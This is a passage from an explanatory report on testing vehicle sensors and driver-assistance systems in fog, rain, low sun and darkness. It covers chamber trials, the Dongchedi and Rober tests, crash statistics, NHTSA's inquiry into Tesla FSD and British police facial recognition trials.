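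The sensor stands at one end, facing dummies and panels of known reflectivity at measured distances. Testers record the scene in clear air and then at each density of fog. If the system misses a dummy 20 m away in 30 of 100 frames when V is 50 m, its miss rate for that distance and density is 30%. By moving the dummy, testers can find the greatest distance at which the system detects it reliably. Testers know what was in the scene, so they avoid the main weakness of recordings from foggy roads, where someone has to guess afterwards.

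A 30 m chamber is too short to test whether a camera detects a pedestrian at 50 m. Testers can partly compensate by thickening the fog. By the fog law, an object 25 m away in fog with V at 50 m keeps 22% of its contrast, the same as an object 50 m away with V at 100 m. But the nearer pedestrian covers four times as many pixels. Halving the distance also makes the lidar echo from a surface wider than the beam four times as strong, even in clear air. A sensor that passes the scaled-down test may therefore fail at the full distance.

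A car at 50 km/h would also cross the whole chamber in about two seconds. Chambers are good for measuring what a sensor can detect, but most are too short to show whether a moving car would brake in time.

### How closely artificial weather resembles the real thing

Artificial fog may match natural fog in visibility but not in droplet size. Stage fog machines, which vaporise a mixture of water and glycol, tend to make finer droplets than those in natural fog. When droplets are no larger than about the wavelength of light, infrared usually passes through them more easily than visible light does. Such fog could make an infrared lidar look better compared with a camera than it would on a real foggy road. Careful testers therefore measure droplet size as well as visibility.

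A less obvious fault of artificial rain is that its drops can fall too slowly. A drop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 m/s in natural rain, but it needs several metres of fall to reach that speed. If it started at rest from a nozzle 2.2 m above the sensor's line of sight, it would cross that line at about 80% of full speed. Slower drops spend longer in the air, so at the same measured rainfall rate, the chamber's air would hold about 25% more water than the air in natural rain, and the sensor would have more drops to see through.

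Most of the harm rain does to a camera's view comes from water on the windscreen, reflections from the road and spray from other vehicles. Falling drops often matter less, because even in very heavy rain visibility through them is usually several hundred metres, far more than a car needs to stop from town speeds. AAA's tank reproduced water on the windscreen fairly well but omitted reflections and spray. A curtain of water from overhead pipes can put an unrealistic amount of water in the air, while the road below has no traffic to throw up spray.

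Snow is even harder to imitate. Machine-made snow consists largely of frozen droplets, which are denser than natural flakes and don't drift or stick in the same way. A short test also leaves out the slush that slowly builds up on a bumper, which can block a radar that falling snow would hardly affect. In a realistic snow test, testers would drive for half an hour first, then photograph every sensor before starting the run.

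### Waiting for real weather

In natural weather, testers don't have to show that the droplets are a realistic size, and the car can drive at full speed. Satellite positioning in the test car and on the target records their positions, even when nobody can see the target. Instruments beside the track measure visibility or rainfall throughout.

Outdoor trials are difficult because the weather changes between runs. Suppose visibility is 100 m when one car approaches a dummy, but has fallen to 60 m when a second car takes its turn ten minutes later. The dummy's contrast at 50 m will have dropped from 22% to 8%, so the second car could brake later even if it has the better camera. Testers can reduce this problem by alternating the cars, so that both drive in thick and thin fog, or by fitting the competing sensors to a single vehicle. Alternating works only if the fog lasts for enough runs, and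 a team may book a track for a fortnight and get no fog.

Using recordings of ordinary driving avoids the wait for bad weather, but the foggy scenes can differ from the clear ones in more than the fog, as they do in K-Radar and TruckScenes. In a proper trial, the team would place the same target on the same road in clear weather and in fog.

Weather is a minor part of official test schemes. Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers' evidence for rain and low sun. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, a draft standard for passenger cars, puts its methods for night and special weather in an informative appendix, apart from the main test methods for signals, obstacles, pedestrians and other traffic.

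### Low sun

Low sun is the condition with the least track evidence. AAA chose not to run any of its 2021 tests with the sun near the horizon, and Euro NCAP's rules forbid driving towards direct sun. Both wanted repeatable results, which are very difficult to get while the sun is setting.

Around the equinoxes at the latitude of southern California, the setting sun sinks by about 12 degrees an hour, so it drops from 10 degrees above the horizon to 5 in 24 minutes. If each run takes four minutes, including the drive back and the reset, the team can fit in six runs. That is too few to compare two cars properly, and adding runs from the next evening may not help because the air may be hazier.

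The track also has to point at the sun. At 50 degrees north, the point on the horizon where the sun sets moves through about 75 degrees between midwinter and midsummer. A straight track lines up with the setting sun only around two dates a year, and either may be cloudy. On a large open area of asphalt, the team can turn the whole test to follow the sun, but they need to add temporary lane markings if the car relies on them.

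For trials in low sun, a small number of natural runs, with a light meter beside the camera, would probably be better than a hundred runs under a lamp. A lamp would need to be very bright, since even a low sun in a clear sky can deliver tens of thousands of lux to a surface that faces it. It would also move differently in the image. The sun is so far away that it stays in the same part of the image as the car drives straight ahead, and its disc stays the same size. A lamp 100 m ahead doubles in apparent size after the car has driven 50 m, and it slides towards the edge of the image unless it stands directly in the car's path. A camera may therefore recover from a lamp when the sun would still be blinding it.

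### Dongchedi's test of 36 cars

In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car-information and trading platform, published videos of a far larger test than AAA's. The test put 36 cars from more than 20 brands through staged versions of typical accidents with their driver-assistance systems switched on. According to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), Dongchedi closed a real highway for the six highway scenarios and had other cars driving nearby in most of them. Using a real highway had an advantage over a test track because some manufacturers restrict certain functions to public roads.

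In one scenario, the car ahead swerved, revealing a stationary vehicle. In another, an imitation boar darted across the road. Two took place at night: a construction zone with a truck protruding into the lane, and an unlit car stopped across two lanes. None involved rain or fog. Nine more scenarios took place on city roads.

ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 highway runs (24%) and 103 of 233 city runs (44%). No car passed everything. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X, which rely on cameras alone, did best on the highway, with five passes out of six. A car with the average 24% chance of passing each scenario would pass five or more of the six about once in 260 attempts, so Tesla's lead under these conditions was probably more than luck.

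Most other differences between cars are too small to trust. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that each car attempted each scenario only once. Two identical cars, each with an even chance of passing any given scenario, would be two or more passes apart after six scenarios nearly 40% of the time. Chance alone could therefore explain why the Aito M9 passed three highway scenarios and the cheaper M8 passed one. Electrek also noted that cars of the same brand gave wildly different results and that a repeat might reverse some of them.

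The results also don't isolate the effect of darkness. Luo reports that 47% of cars avoided a crash in the night scenario with the truck, about twice the pass rate for the highway runs as a whole. Since darkness presumably didn't help, this scenario was probably easier than the one with the boar, which only one car avoided. To measure the effect of darkness, Dongchedi would have had to stage the same scene by day. The set of cars also changed between scenarios, because some were too damaged to continue and only the best car of each brand attempted some of the harder tests.

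The manufacturers said little against the test in public. The Huawei-led alliance behind Aito declined to comment on what it called the "so-called test", according to GCN's *Tesla outperforms BYD, Xiaomi and Huawei in roadside ADAS tests*, and BYD and Xiaomi did not immediately respond. Companies with good results publicised them. Elon Musk reposted the video, and a GAC Toyota executive pointed to his company's seven passes in nine city scenarios. An executive at Voyah, which had no car in the test, called for mandatory national safety standards.

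Most of the detailed objections came from bloggers. ChinaEVHome reports their complaint that speed and following distance varied between models. This would matter a lot in the swerving-car scenario, because at 100 km/h an extra 20 m of following distance gives the system another 0.7 seconds. The comparison was unfair if the testers chose the gap, but if the car's own software chose it, following too closely is a fault that the test rightly exposed. Dongchedi's driver often remarked that cars were too close. Critics also alleged human interference and blocked sensors in some runs. Dongchedi replied that it had tested every car under standardised conditions and that the results applied only to those scenarios. KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests* reports that Dongchedi also complained that people were misusing the videos to spread false claims.

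Dongchedi has commercial interests that could influence its testing. China Money Network's *ByteDance Prepares Subsidiary Dongchedi for IPO* (2024) describes advertising as its main source of revenue, and EqualOcean's *ByteDance Spins Off Dcar* notes that it also provides services to car brands and dealers. By February 2026 it was considering a Hong Kong share listing that could raise at least $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance-backed Dongchedi is said to consider Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Its dependence on the car industry gives it reason to avoid embarrassing carmakers, but dramatic crashes attract viewers, and the series had more than 9 million views on one Chinese site within about a week. State television's role is also unclear, because CCTV News first presented the footage as a joint project, then edited its post to credit Dongchedi alone.

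Still, the test found a kind of failure that a standard braking test would miss. Many cars tried to swerve before they braked, even with a vehicle alongside, which left them too little time to stop. Xiaomi's SU7 indicated that it was braking for the stationary car, stopped slowing for a few moments, then braked again too late. Some cars that had passed Dongchedi's earlier emergency-braking tests did worse with the full driver-assistance system in control. Engineers can investigate such behaviour after seeing it once, but they need repeated attempts to estimate how often it occurs or to tell which of two similar cars is safer.

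### Rober's comparison of camera and lidar

Four months earlier, Rober (2025) had staged the kind of bad weather that Dongchedi left out. In *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with more than 65 million YouTube subscribers, compared a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, with a lidar-equipped car. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test* identifies that car as a prototype based on a Lexus RX.

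Five of the six tests used a child-sized dummy as the obstacle. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot drives into Wile E Coyote fake road wall* (2025) reports that the Tesla stopped when the dummy stood still, when it moved and when bright lights shone at the car. The Tesla failed to stop in fog and in heavy rain, and in the last test it drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The lidar car detected the dummy in all conditions and braked for the wall.

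The painted wall got most of the attention but matters least, since drivers don't encounter painted walls. The fog result is more relevant, but the video's description doesn't give the visibility in the fog or the rainfall rate. Without those figures, nobody can repeat the test or say how common such conditions are. Electrek called the rain "quite spectacular", which suggests it was heavier than the rain in most storms.

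Although the lidar's light crosses the fog twice, its success is consistent with the fog law because a lidar can emit more power than it needs in clear air. The lidar would fail too in thick enough fog, but Rober's single demonstration doesn't show how thick that would be.

The video is also not a clean comparison of sensors, because the two cars ran different software and one was a prototype. Tesla has to limit false braking across a large fleet, whereas a demonstration car can brake for anything. None of the six tests sent the cars through fog or rain with no obstacle behind it. If the lidar car had also stopped for water alone, its success with the dummy would mean much less.

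Hawkins (2025), in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird*, examined the objections to the test. Some viewers claimed that Autopilot was off when the Tesla hit the wall. Rober then released footage that showed it engaged a few seconds before the crash, though it disengaged just before impact. US regulators had already found the same behaviour in 16 real crashes, so the disengagement isn't evidence of a trick. Others argued that he should have used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's newer system. Hawkins replied that it uses the same cameras. That is a fair defence if the test is of cameras, but newer software may interpret the same images better, so the results apply only to Autopilot.

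The Tesla was travelling at 39 mph when Rober engaged Autopilot in the published video and at 42 mph in footage he released later, which suggests more than one attempt. Hawkins considers this normal for YouTube, but it matters more than he allows. It does little to weaken the finding that the Tesla can fail, since one real failure is enough to establish that. However, a success chosen from several attempts would show only that the lidar car sometimes stops, and Rober doesn't say in his description how many attempts either car made.

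Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, supplied the winning car. Rober states in the video's description that Luminar paid him nothing and that the video was not a paid promotion. He also advertises his educational kits there through a link named after lidar. Transport Topics' *Luminar Stock Jumps as Viral Video Backs Its Tech Over Tesla* reports that Luminar's shares rose 27% on the first trading day after publication. Luminar shared the video on social media and, according to Hawkins, promoted it on its website before removing it. Luminar declined to comment, and Tesla did not respond. A test is not an independent trial when one manufacturer provides the car and benefits from the result, even if it pays nothing.

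Tesla's failures in Rober's fog are consistent with its success on Dongchedi's highway. Dongchedi tested decisions in traffic, in clear air, where cameras see well and results depend heavily on the driving software. Rober's fog hid most of the scene from the camera. Neither test ran the same scenario in both clear air and measured fog, so a buyer who watched only one of the videos could misjudge camera-only cars.

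## What crash statistics and crash investigations show

The testers staged the danger in every trial so far, whereas crash records cover real pedestrians, real fog and drivers who weren't expecting a test. Police reports on thousands of crashes can show whether cars with a system crash less often in the dark, and an investigation of a few crashes can show how the system failed.

### Comparing cars with and without a system

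Comparing crashes per car with and without AEB can mislead, because cars with AEB tend to be newer, and their owners may drive more or in heavier traffic. Analysts rarely know how far each car has travelled, let alone how far in fog.

Many therefore estimate exposure from other crashes, a method called quasi-induced exposure. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses it. (PARTS is the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data.) The analysts count the crashes that the system should prevent, S, and a set of control crashes that it shouldn't affect, C. For a system that brakes for the car ahead, a natural control is a crash in which another driver hits the car from behind, because this depends mostly on how much its owner drives and in what traffic. The estimated reduction is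 then

1 − (S₁ / C₁) / (S₀ / C₀)

where 1 stands for cars with the system and 0 for cars without it. Suppose cars with AEB run into the car ahead 600 times and other drivers hit them from behind 1,200 times, while cars without AEB have 900 crashes of each kind. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, so the estimated reduction is 50%. The raw counts, 600 against 900, would have suggested only 33%.

The calculation also works for one condition at a time. If analysts count only crashes at night, the control crashes stand in for the amount of night driving, so analysts don't need a record of it. But AEB must not affect the control crashes. If it sometimes brakes so hard that the driver behind can't stop, the resulting crash adds to C₁ and makes the system look better than it is.

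Other differences between the cars can distort the result. Buyers who pay extra for AEB may be more careful drivers, and the cars that have it may also have better headlamps. A system that turns a serious crash into a minor one may keep it out of police records, so that it looks like a crash avoided. Some drivers switch the system off, which makes it look less effective than it is. The PARTS data show which features a car left the factory with, but not whether they were on at the time of the crash. If a system that prevents half of crashes is off in a tenth of cars, the measured reduction will be 45%.

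### The gap on unlit roads

In IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), Jessica Cicchino analysed nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. She compared identical vehicles with and without pedestrian AEB, and accounted for headlamp quality and drivers' age and gender.

Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall and 30% fewer that caused injury. For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also had details of the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing.

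| Circumstances | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% |
| Night, without street lighting | None |
| Speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph (48 to 56 km/h) | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | None |
| Car turning | None |

Although the overall figure was 27%, there was no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night. This matters because three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

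The street-lighting result helps narrow down the cause. Tired or drunk drivers and pedestrians are more common at night whether or not the road has lamps, yet the systems worked as well under lamps as in daylight, so something about unlit roads must have stopped them from working. It could be the darkness, but unlit roads also tend to be fast, and the systems made no difference on fast roads either. With only 650 crashes, it is hard to separate the effects of darkness and speed. Track tests can do so by holding speed constant, and in the institute's own tests of eight small SUVs, most did worse in the dark. The crash data and track tests are much more convincing together than either is alone.

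The "no difference" result is also imprecise. If 100 of the 650 crashes took place on unlit roads at night, and half of those involved cars with the system, chance variation could hide a true reduction of about 30%. The study is good evidence that the systems worked less well on unlit roads at night, but not that they had no effect there.

These cars are also old by now. David Aylor, who managed the institute's tests, pointed out at the time that the better night-time systems were too new to appear in the crash data. The finding still led the institute to develop the night ratings it introduced later that year.

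### Newer estimates by light and weather

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) is much larger and covers newer cars. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and MITRE, the non-profit that runs PARTS, matched these records with police reports from 16 states. The matching identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes, including 2.1 million in crashes relevant to the features under study.

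Cars with AEB had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. A November 2025 follow-up, summarised in PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, with the largest reduction for the newest cars.

Pedestrian AEB had a much smaller effect. It reduced frontal crashes with non-motorists by 9%, the first statistically significant effect that PARTS had measured for it. Cicchino found a 27% reduction. The studies covered different vehicle models and counted different crashes, since PARTS included cyclists as well as pedestrians, but a threefold difference between two careful studies is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

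The contrast between 49% and 9% probably also reflects differences in perception. A car ahead is large, returns a strong radar echo and has rear lamps and reflectors, so it is one of the easier things to detect at night. That would also explain an earlier finding in PARTS's *Largest Government-Automaker Study Shows Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking Reduce* (2022), that AEB continued to perform well in poor light and bad weather. The release measures AEB by rear-end crashes, so this finding doesn't extend to pedestrians or contradict Cicchino's result for them.

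The 2025 study also broke down the rear-end results by light, weather and road surface. Such estimates are harder to interpret than track results, because rain affects braking as well as the camera's view. At 50 km/h, a car that can brake at 1 g on a dry road stops in about 10 m, but it needs about 16 m if a wet surface limits it to 0.6 g. AEB could therefore prevent fewer crashes in the rain even if it detected every car on time. Police forms also typically record "fog" or "rain" as a category that an officer ticks afterwards, so a crash at a visibility of 40 m can be counted together with one at 600 m.

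PARTS's latest study of conditions, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026), takes a simpler approach. It compares the share of cars with a given feature among those that crashed in different conditions, and doesn't estimate overall effectiveness. If half the cars on the road have AEB and it prevents half of their rear-end crashes, they will make up a third of the cars that run into the vehicle ahead, compared with half in a condition where AEB does nothing. A higher share in the dark than in daylight therefore suggests that the system is less effective in the dark. It could also mean that owners of newer cars do more of their driving at night, so the method is better at identifying conditions worth testing than at measuring how much effectiveness is lost.

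PARTS is not fully independent of the carmakers. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* explains that the US government pays for the work and MITRE does the analysis, but every participant must agree before a study goes ahead, and NHTSA has one vote, like each of the others. Members can compare their own cars with an anonymous average. The headline results pool all the carmakers, so they can't show a buyer which carmaker's system fails in the dark. Tesla was not among the 11 carmakers PARTS listed in January 2025.

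### Whether better-rated cars crash less

If track tests measure something useful, cars that do well in them should have fewer crashes on the road. PARTS examined this for rear-end crashes in its 2025 study. It grouped cars by whether they had met NHTSA's criteria for brake support, which adds force when the driver brakes too gently, and also by whether they had touched the target in an automatic braking test at 45 mph (72 km/h). PARTS doesn't list either comparison among its key findings. Both comparisons concern braking for a vehicle ahead, so even a strong link wouldn't validate a rating for pedestrians at night.

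To check the IIHS night ratings directly, analysts would compare pedestrian crashes on unlit roads between cars with high and low ratings. If the two groups are driven about the same distance and the higher-rated cars have 30% fewer such crashes, a study needs about 250 crashes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true difference is 9%, it needs about 3,500. A national database could supply 250, but only after the rated cars have been on sale for several years, and by then the makers will have changed the software or the cameras. The institute could use such a study to judge whether its test was a good one, but the results would come too late to help most people who bought the cars.

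### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crashes in thick fog with a particular system in control are too rare to study statistically, so regulators have to rely on investigations. The most relevant one is NHTSA's inquiry into FSD, Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It had received four reports of Teslas that crashed with FSD engaged after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The reports came in under a 2021 standing order that requires companies to notify the agency of certain crashes involving driver assistance or automation.

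NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility more narrowly than the everyday meaning. The definition covers conditions "that the vehicle cannot clear", and a footnote explains that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlamps may clear darkness. The inquiry is therefore mainly about glare, fog and dust, and a good outcome for Tesla wouldn't establish how well FSD handles an unlit road in the rain.

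By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, seven from the mandatory reports or the press and two from Tesla. NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. It also listed six more recent incidents that might be related.

In the first stage, in 2024, NHTSA asked whether FSD detected poor visibility and responded appropriately. It now asks whether FSD's degradation detection recognises that the cameras are impaired and warns the driver in time to respond. So far, it has found that the warnings came late or not at all. NHTSA also found more crashes in similar surroundings in Tesla's answers. In each of them, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

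In this combination of failures, the camera loses the car in front, the software doesn't detect the loss, and the driver, who has had no warning, isn't ready to brake. It is hard to discover on a test track, partly because a professional driver who expects a dummy can't stand in for an unprepared one. The tests also omit some of the conditions, including airborne dust, which neither Euro NCAP's robustness layers nor AAA's trials cover. Digital Trends (2026) reports a driver's unconfirmed account that FSD failed to slow for a level crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. Few test designers would have thought to include that scenario.

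Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla estimates that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which is weak reassurance. An earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, and by Tesla's estimate the update would not have changed the other six. Tesla's engineers also knew about at least the fatal crash when they started, so the nine crashes are not an independent test of the update. NHTSA remains concerned that, even with the update, the system fails to detect or warn of poor visibility.

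There may have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying them consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. One likely reason is that an engineer searching the logs for crashes in fog will most easily find those in which the software recognised the fog, while the crashes of most interest are those in which it didn't. NHTSA seems to have noticed this problem, since its 2024 request counted crashes where the car had detected poor visibility or a consumer had alleged it, and the 2026 version adds conditions that someone identified in a later assessment.

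The cause of even a well-documented crash can be hard to establish. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active or that anything had impaired the cameras. Until someone examines the car's logs, the crash can't be used as evidence for or against the system's ability to perceive hazards in the dark.

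### The glare claim and the tests behind it

Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that photon counting was a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, asks for a technical description of the capability, including how far it "mitigates or eliminates" glare. Tesla must also state which hardware and software versions have it switched on, and provide every test, simulation and study of it in reduced visibility, with dates and the teams responsible. For each crash, Tesla must say whether the car had the capability and whether it would have improved detection. NHTSA also asks for detection distances in fog, smoke and direct sun.

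Investors heard in April 2025 that Tesla had solved glare, but in July 2026 the safety regulator was still asking which cars had the solution. That doesn't show the claim is false, and Tesla may have good tests. But if even one of the newer incidents was a crash in which glare blinded a car with photon counting active, the claim that the technology "eliminates" the problem is wrong, regardless of how many sunny drives went well.

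Outsiders may never see the tests. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked evidence secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use it to improve their own cars and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. The first argument is reasonable for source code or camera designs, but less persuasive for a test result such as how often the system detected a car ahead in low sun. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire later response, so no public version exists. The public knows about the "three of nine" estimate only because NHTSA chose to mention it.

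### Radar and a quieter warning

In its July letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. In *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. That is a guess based on the title, and the document could instead describe a single incident or an argument that Tesla's engineers later rejected.

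Elon Musk has publicly defended the decision, and Jalopnik quotes him as saying that vision became so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. In private messages that Electrek published, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would work better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar made the car less safe.

The argument has some merit, because a second sensor can do harm if the software relies on it at the wrong moment, as happened with the camera in the K-Radar experiments. But better training removed nearly all of the harm in those experiments. Even if cameras alone do better on average, they could still do much worse in fog, where radar still works and the camera doesn't.

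NHTSA has also asked Tesla for the studies behind its 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. Tesla could have had a sensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a driver looking away from the screen won't notice a silent message, and the complaint in the nine crashes is that drivers had too little warning.

What Tesla tells its customers also affects how ready they are to take over. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, told the company in an email that its manuals require drivers to stay attentive at all times, and asked how this fits with its public statements. The July letter quotes 15 of them. Tesla wrote in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote in another that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video said it struggles in fog, rain and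 direct sunlight.

### Tesla's safety figures and the missing mileage

Tesla's public case rests on its overall crash rate. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's recent North American figures. Cars with FSD engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions (those in which an airbag deployed), compared with Tesla's estimate of about 699,000 miles for the US average. Teslas driven by people, with features such as AEB active, travelled about 2.1 million miles. Comparing FSD with these similar cars reduces its advantage from more than sevenfold to between 2.4 and 2.7 times.

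The smaller ratio is still impressive, and nine crashes don't refute it. It is confounded, though, because drivers choose when to engage FSD and take over when it struggles, so it measures the software and the human together. More important here, an overall crash rate is almost no guide to performance in fog. If half a percent of FSD's miles were in fog and it crashed there at 20 times its clear-air rate, its overall rate would be 0.995 + 0.005 × 20 = 1.095 times the clear-air rate, or about 10% higher. Tesla's figure varies by more than that, from 5.1 to 5.7 million miles. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, covers collision rates, lane changes and fixed routes in six cities, but its overview lists no separate results for poor visibility.

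NHTSA's count has the opposite weakness. It includes only crashes in poor visibility, with no record of how often FSD drove safely in those conditions. Nine crashes would be one every 1.1 million miles if FSD covered 10 million miles in glare, fog and dust during the period, but one every 11 million if it covered 100 million. Nobody outside Tesla knows which is closer, and Tesla may not either. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer wouldn't be enough to calculate the crash rate in poor visibility.

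Crash counts can't be used to rank carmakers. Tesla accounts for most of the driver-assistance crashes in the federal reports, but as Teslarati points out, this is partly because its fleet drives far more assisted miles than its rivals' fleets do.

In principle, analysts could estimate how much FSD driving happens in fog by counting control crashes, in which another driver hit a Tesla from behind in fog while FSD was engaged. The estimate would be very rough, because one side of the ratio has only nine crashes, and it would depend on the same labels that Tesla says are incomplete. It would be better if the car logged the visibility as it drove, ideally with a sensor other than the camera under investigation.

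The nine crashes still matter, because defect investigators only need to show that a failure happens, that it happens in common conditions and that it can kill. FSD could be safer than a human driver on average and still have a dangerous fault that Tesla should fix.

### Three years from the fatal crash

The dates in the case show how slowly this kind of evidence accumulates.

| Date | Event | Months since the fatal crash |
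|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla with FSD engaged kills a pedestrian | 0 |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the crash | 7 |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens the preliminary evaluation | 11 |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis | 28 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA requests the photon-counting tests | 31 |
| 23 September 2026 | Extended deadline for those tests | 34 |

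Some of the delay came before NHTSA could act. In August 2025 the agency opened a separate audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), into how promptly Tesla reports its crashes. But the investigation itself took most of the time, and the number of cars it covered grew by about 800,000 while it was under way. The software also changed. Tesla is already promising earlier hazard prediction in version 15 of FSD, so the agency may reach a conclusion about software that few cars still run.

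Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline by six weeks for eight of the 24 answers, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the individual crashes. In October, Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way, and there is no public sign since then of a recall or a decision to close the investigation. Electrek describes an engineering analysis as the last step before either outcome.

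The analysis may produce independent test results. In an earlier engineering analysis of Autopilot, NHTSA examined the cars directly and compared Autopilot on the road with other companies' systems, including how well each detected and responded to objects. If it did the same for FSD in low sun, it could check the photon-counting claim without relying on Tesla's tests. Even if there is a recall, NHTSA may investigate again, as it did with Autopilot. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software fix. By April 2024, NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had it.

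## Field trials outside road vehicles

It's easier to find out what a fixed camera missed than what a car missed, because a fixed camera watches one place. Testers can send known people past a police facial recognition camera that covers a stretch of pavement, and station observers beside a wind farm camera that covers a patch of sky. After a crash on a public road, nobody has a complete record of what the car failed to detect.

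The results are mixed. In one English city, a facial recognition system identified about half of the people it should have, although it later scored 89% in a test run by a laboratory. Cameras that detect eagles have done better. But these trials provide little evidence about performance in bad weather, because the most detailed ones used video from five sunny days.

### Police cameras in Cardiff and London

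Live facial recognition compares faces in a video feed with a watchlist of wanted or missing people and alerts officers when it finds a match. South Wales Police began using it in June 2017, at the Champions League final in Cardiff. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) assessed the system for Cardiff University in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* and ran their own field trial. According to ID Tech Wire, they found that it could correctly identify a person 76% of the time.

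BBC News' *Police facial recognition 'needs considerable investment'* reports that the accuracy of South Wales Police's system had improved since 2017 but got worse in bad light or big crowds. Biometric Update's *South Wales Police facial recognition system accuracy improving* adds that the cameras worked poorly in low light and that the system froze or lagged when several faces appeared at once. An evening football match combines darkness with a crowd, so an overall figure of 76% can't show how much each one affected accuracy.

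Police had many chances to measure how light affects facial recognition. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* counts 69 trials in South Wales between 2017 and 2020, and ten in London between 2016 and 2019. But when police search for wanted people, nobody knows how many walk past without triggering an alert, so to measure a miss rate, testers need volunteers and a record of each time they pass the camera.

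The Home Office paid for a trial of this kind, described in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NeoFace, the software that both forces used. In July and August 2022, 405 people, mostly hired through acting agencies, walked past police cameras during four real deployments in London and one in Cardiff. Each wore a barcode, which staff scanned after every pass. The laboratory later compared the saved video with a watchlist of the participants' photographs and about 178,000 custody photographs of other people.

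NeoFace recognised the participants in 89% of about 4,000 passes, up from 72% for earlier versions. With a more typical watchlist of 10,000 photographs, the laboratory expected one false alert for every 6,000 people. All five days were bright and sunny, so the laboratory could not analyse the effect of weather. People wore sunglasses and sunhats, but the software was not tested in rain, at dusk or under street lighting.

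Weather still disrupted the trial in Cardiff, where 33 °C heat made the cameras malfunction. The replacement was installed without the usual adjustments. It recorded faces at a smaller size and at less favourable angles, and recognition fell significantly. When the laboratory later loosened the face-detection settings and reran the video, Cardiff had the best result of the five deployments. Officers can change settings during a deployment, but this doesn't help recognise people who have already passed the cameras.

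Looser settings for the London video raised the overall recognition rate from 85% to 89% and the number of false alerts from ten to twelve. The headline figure therefore comes from software that experts had tuned to the same footage they used to score it. A police force that sets up its cameras in a hurry is unlikely to match it.

### The same sunshine, four years later

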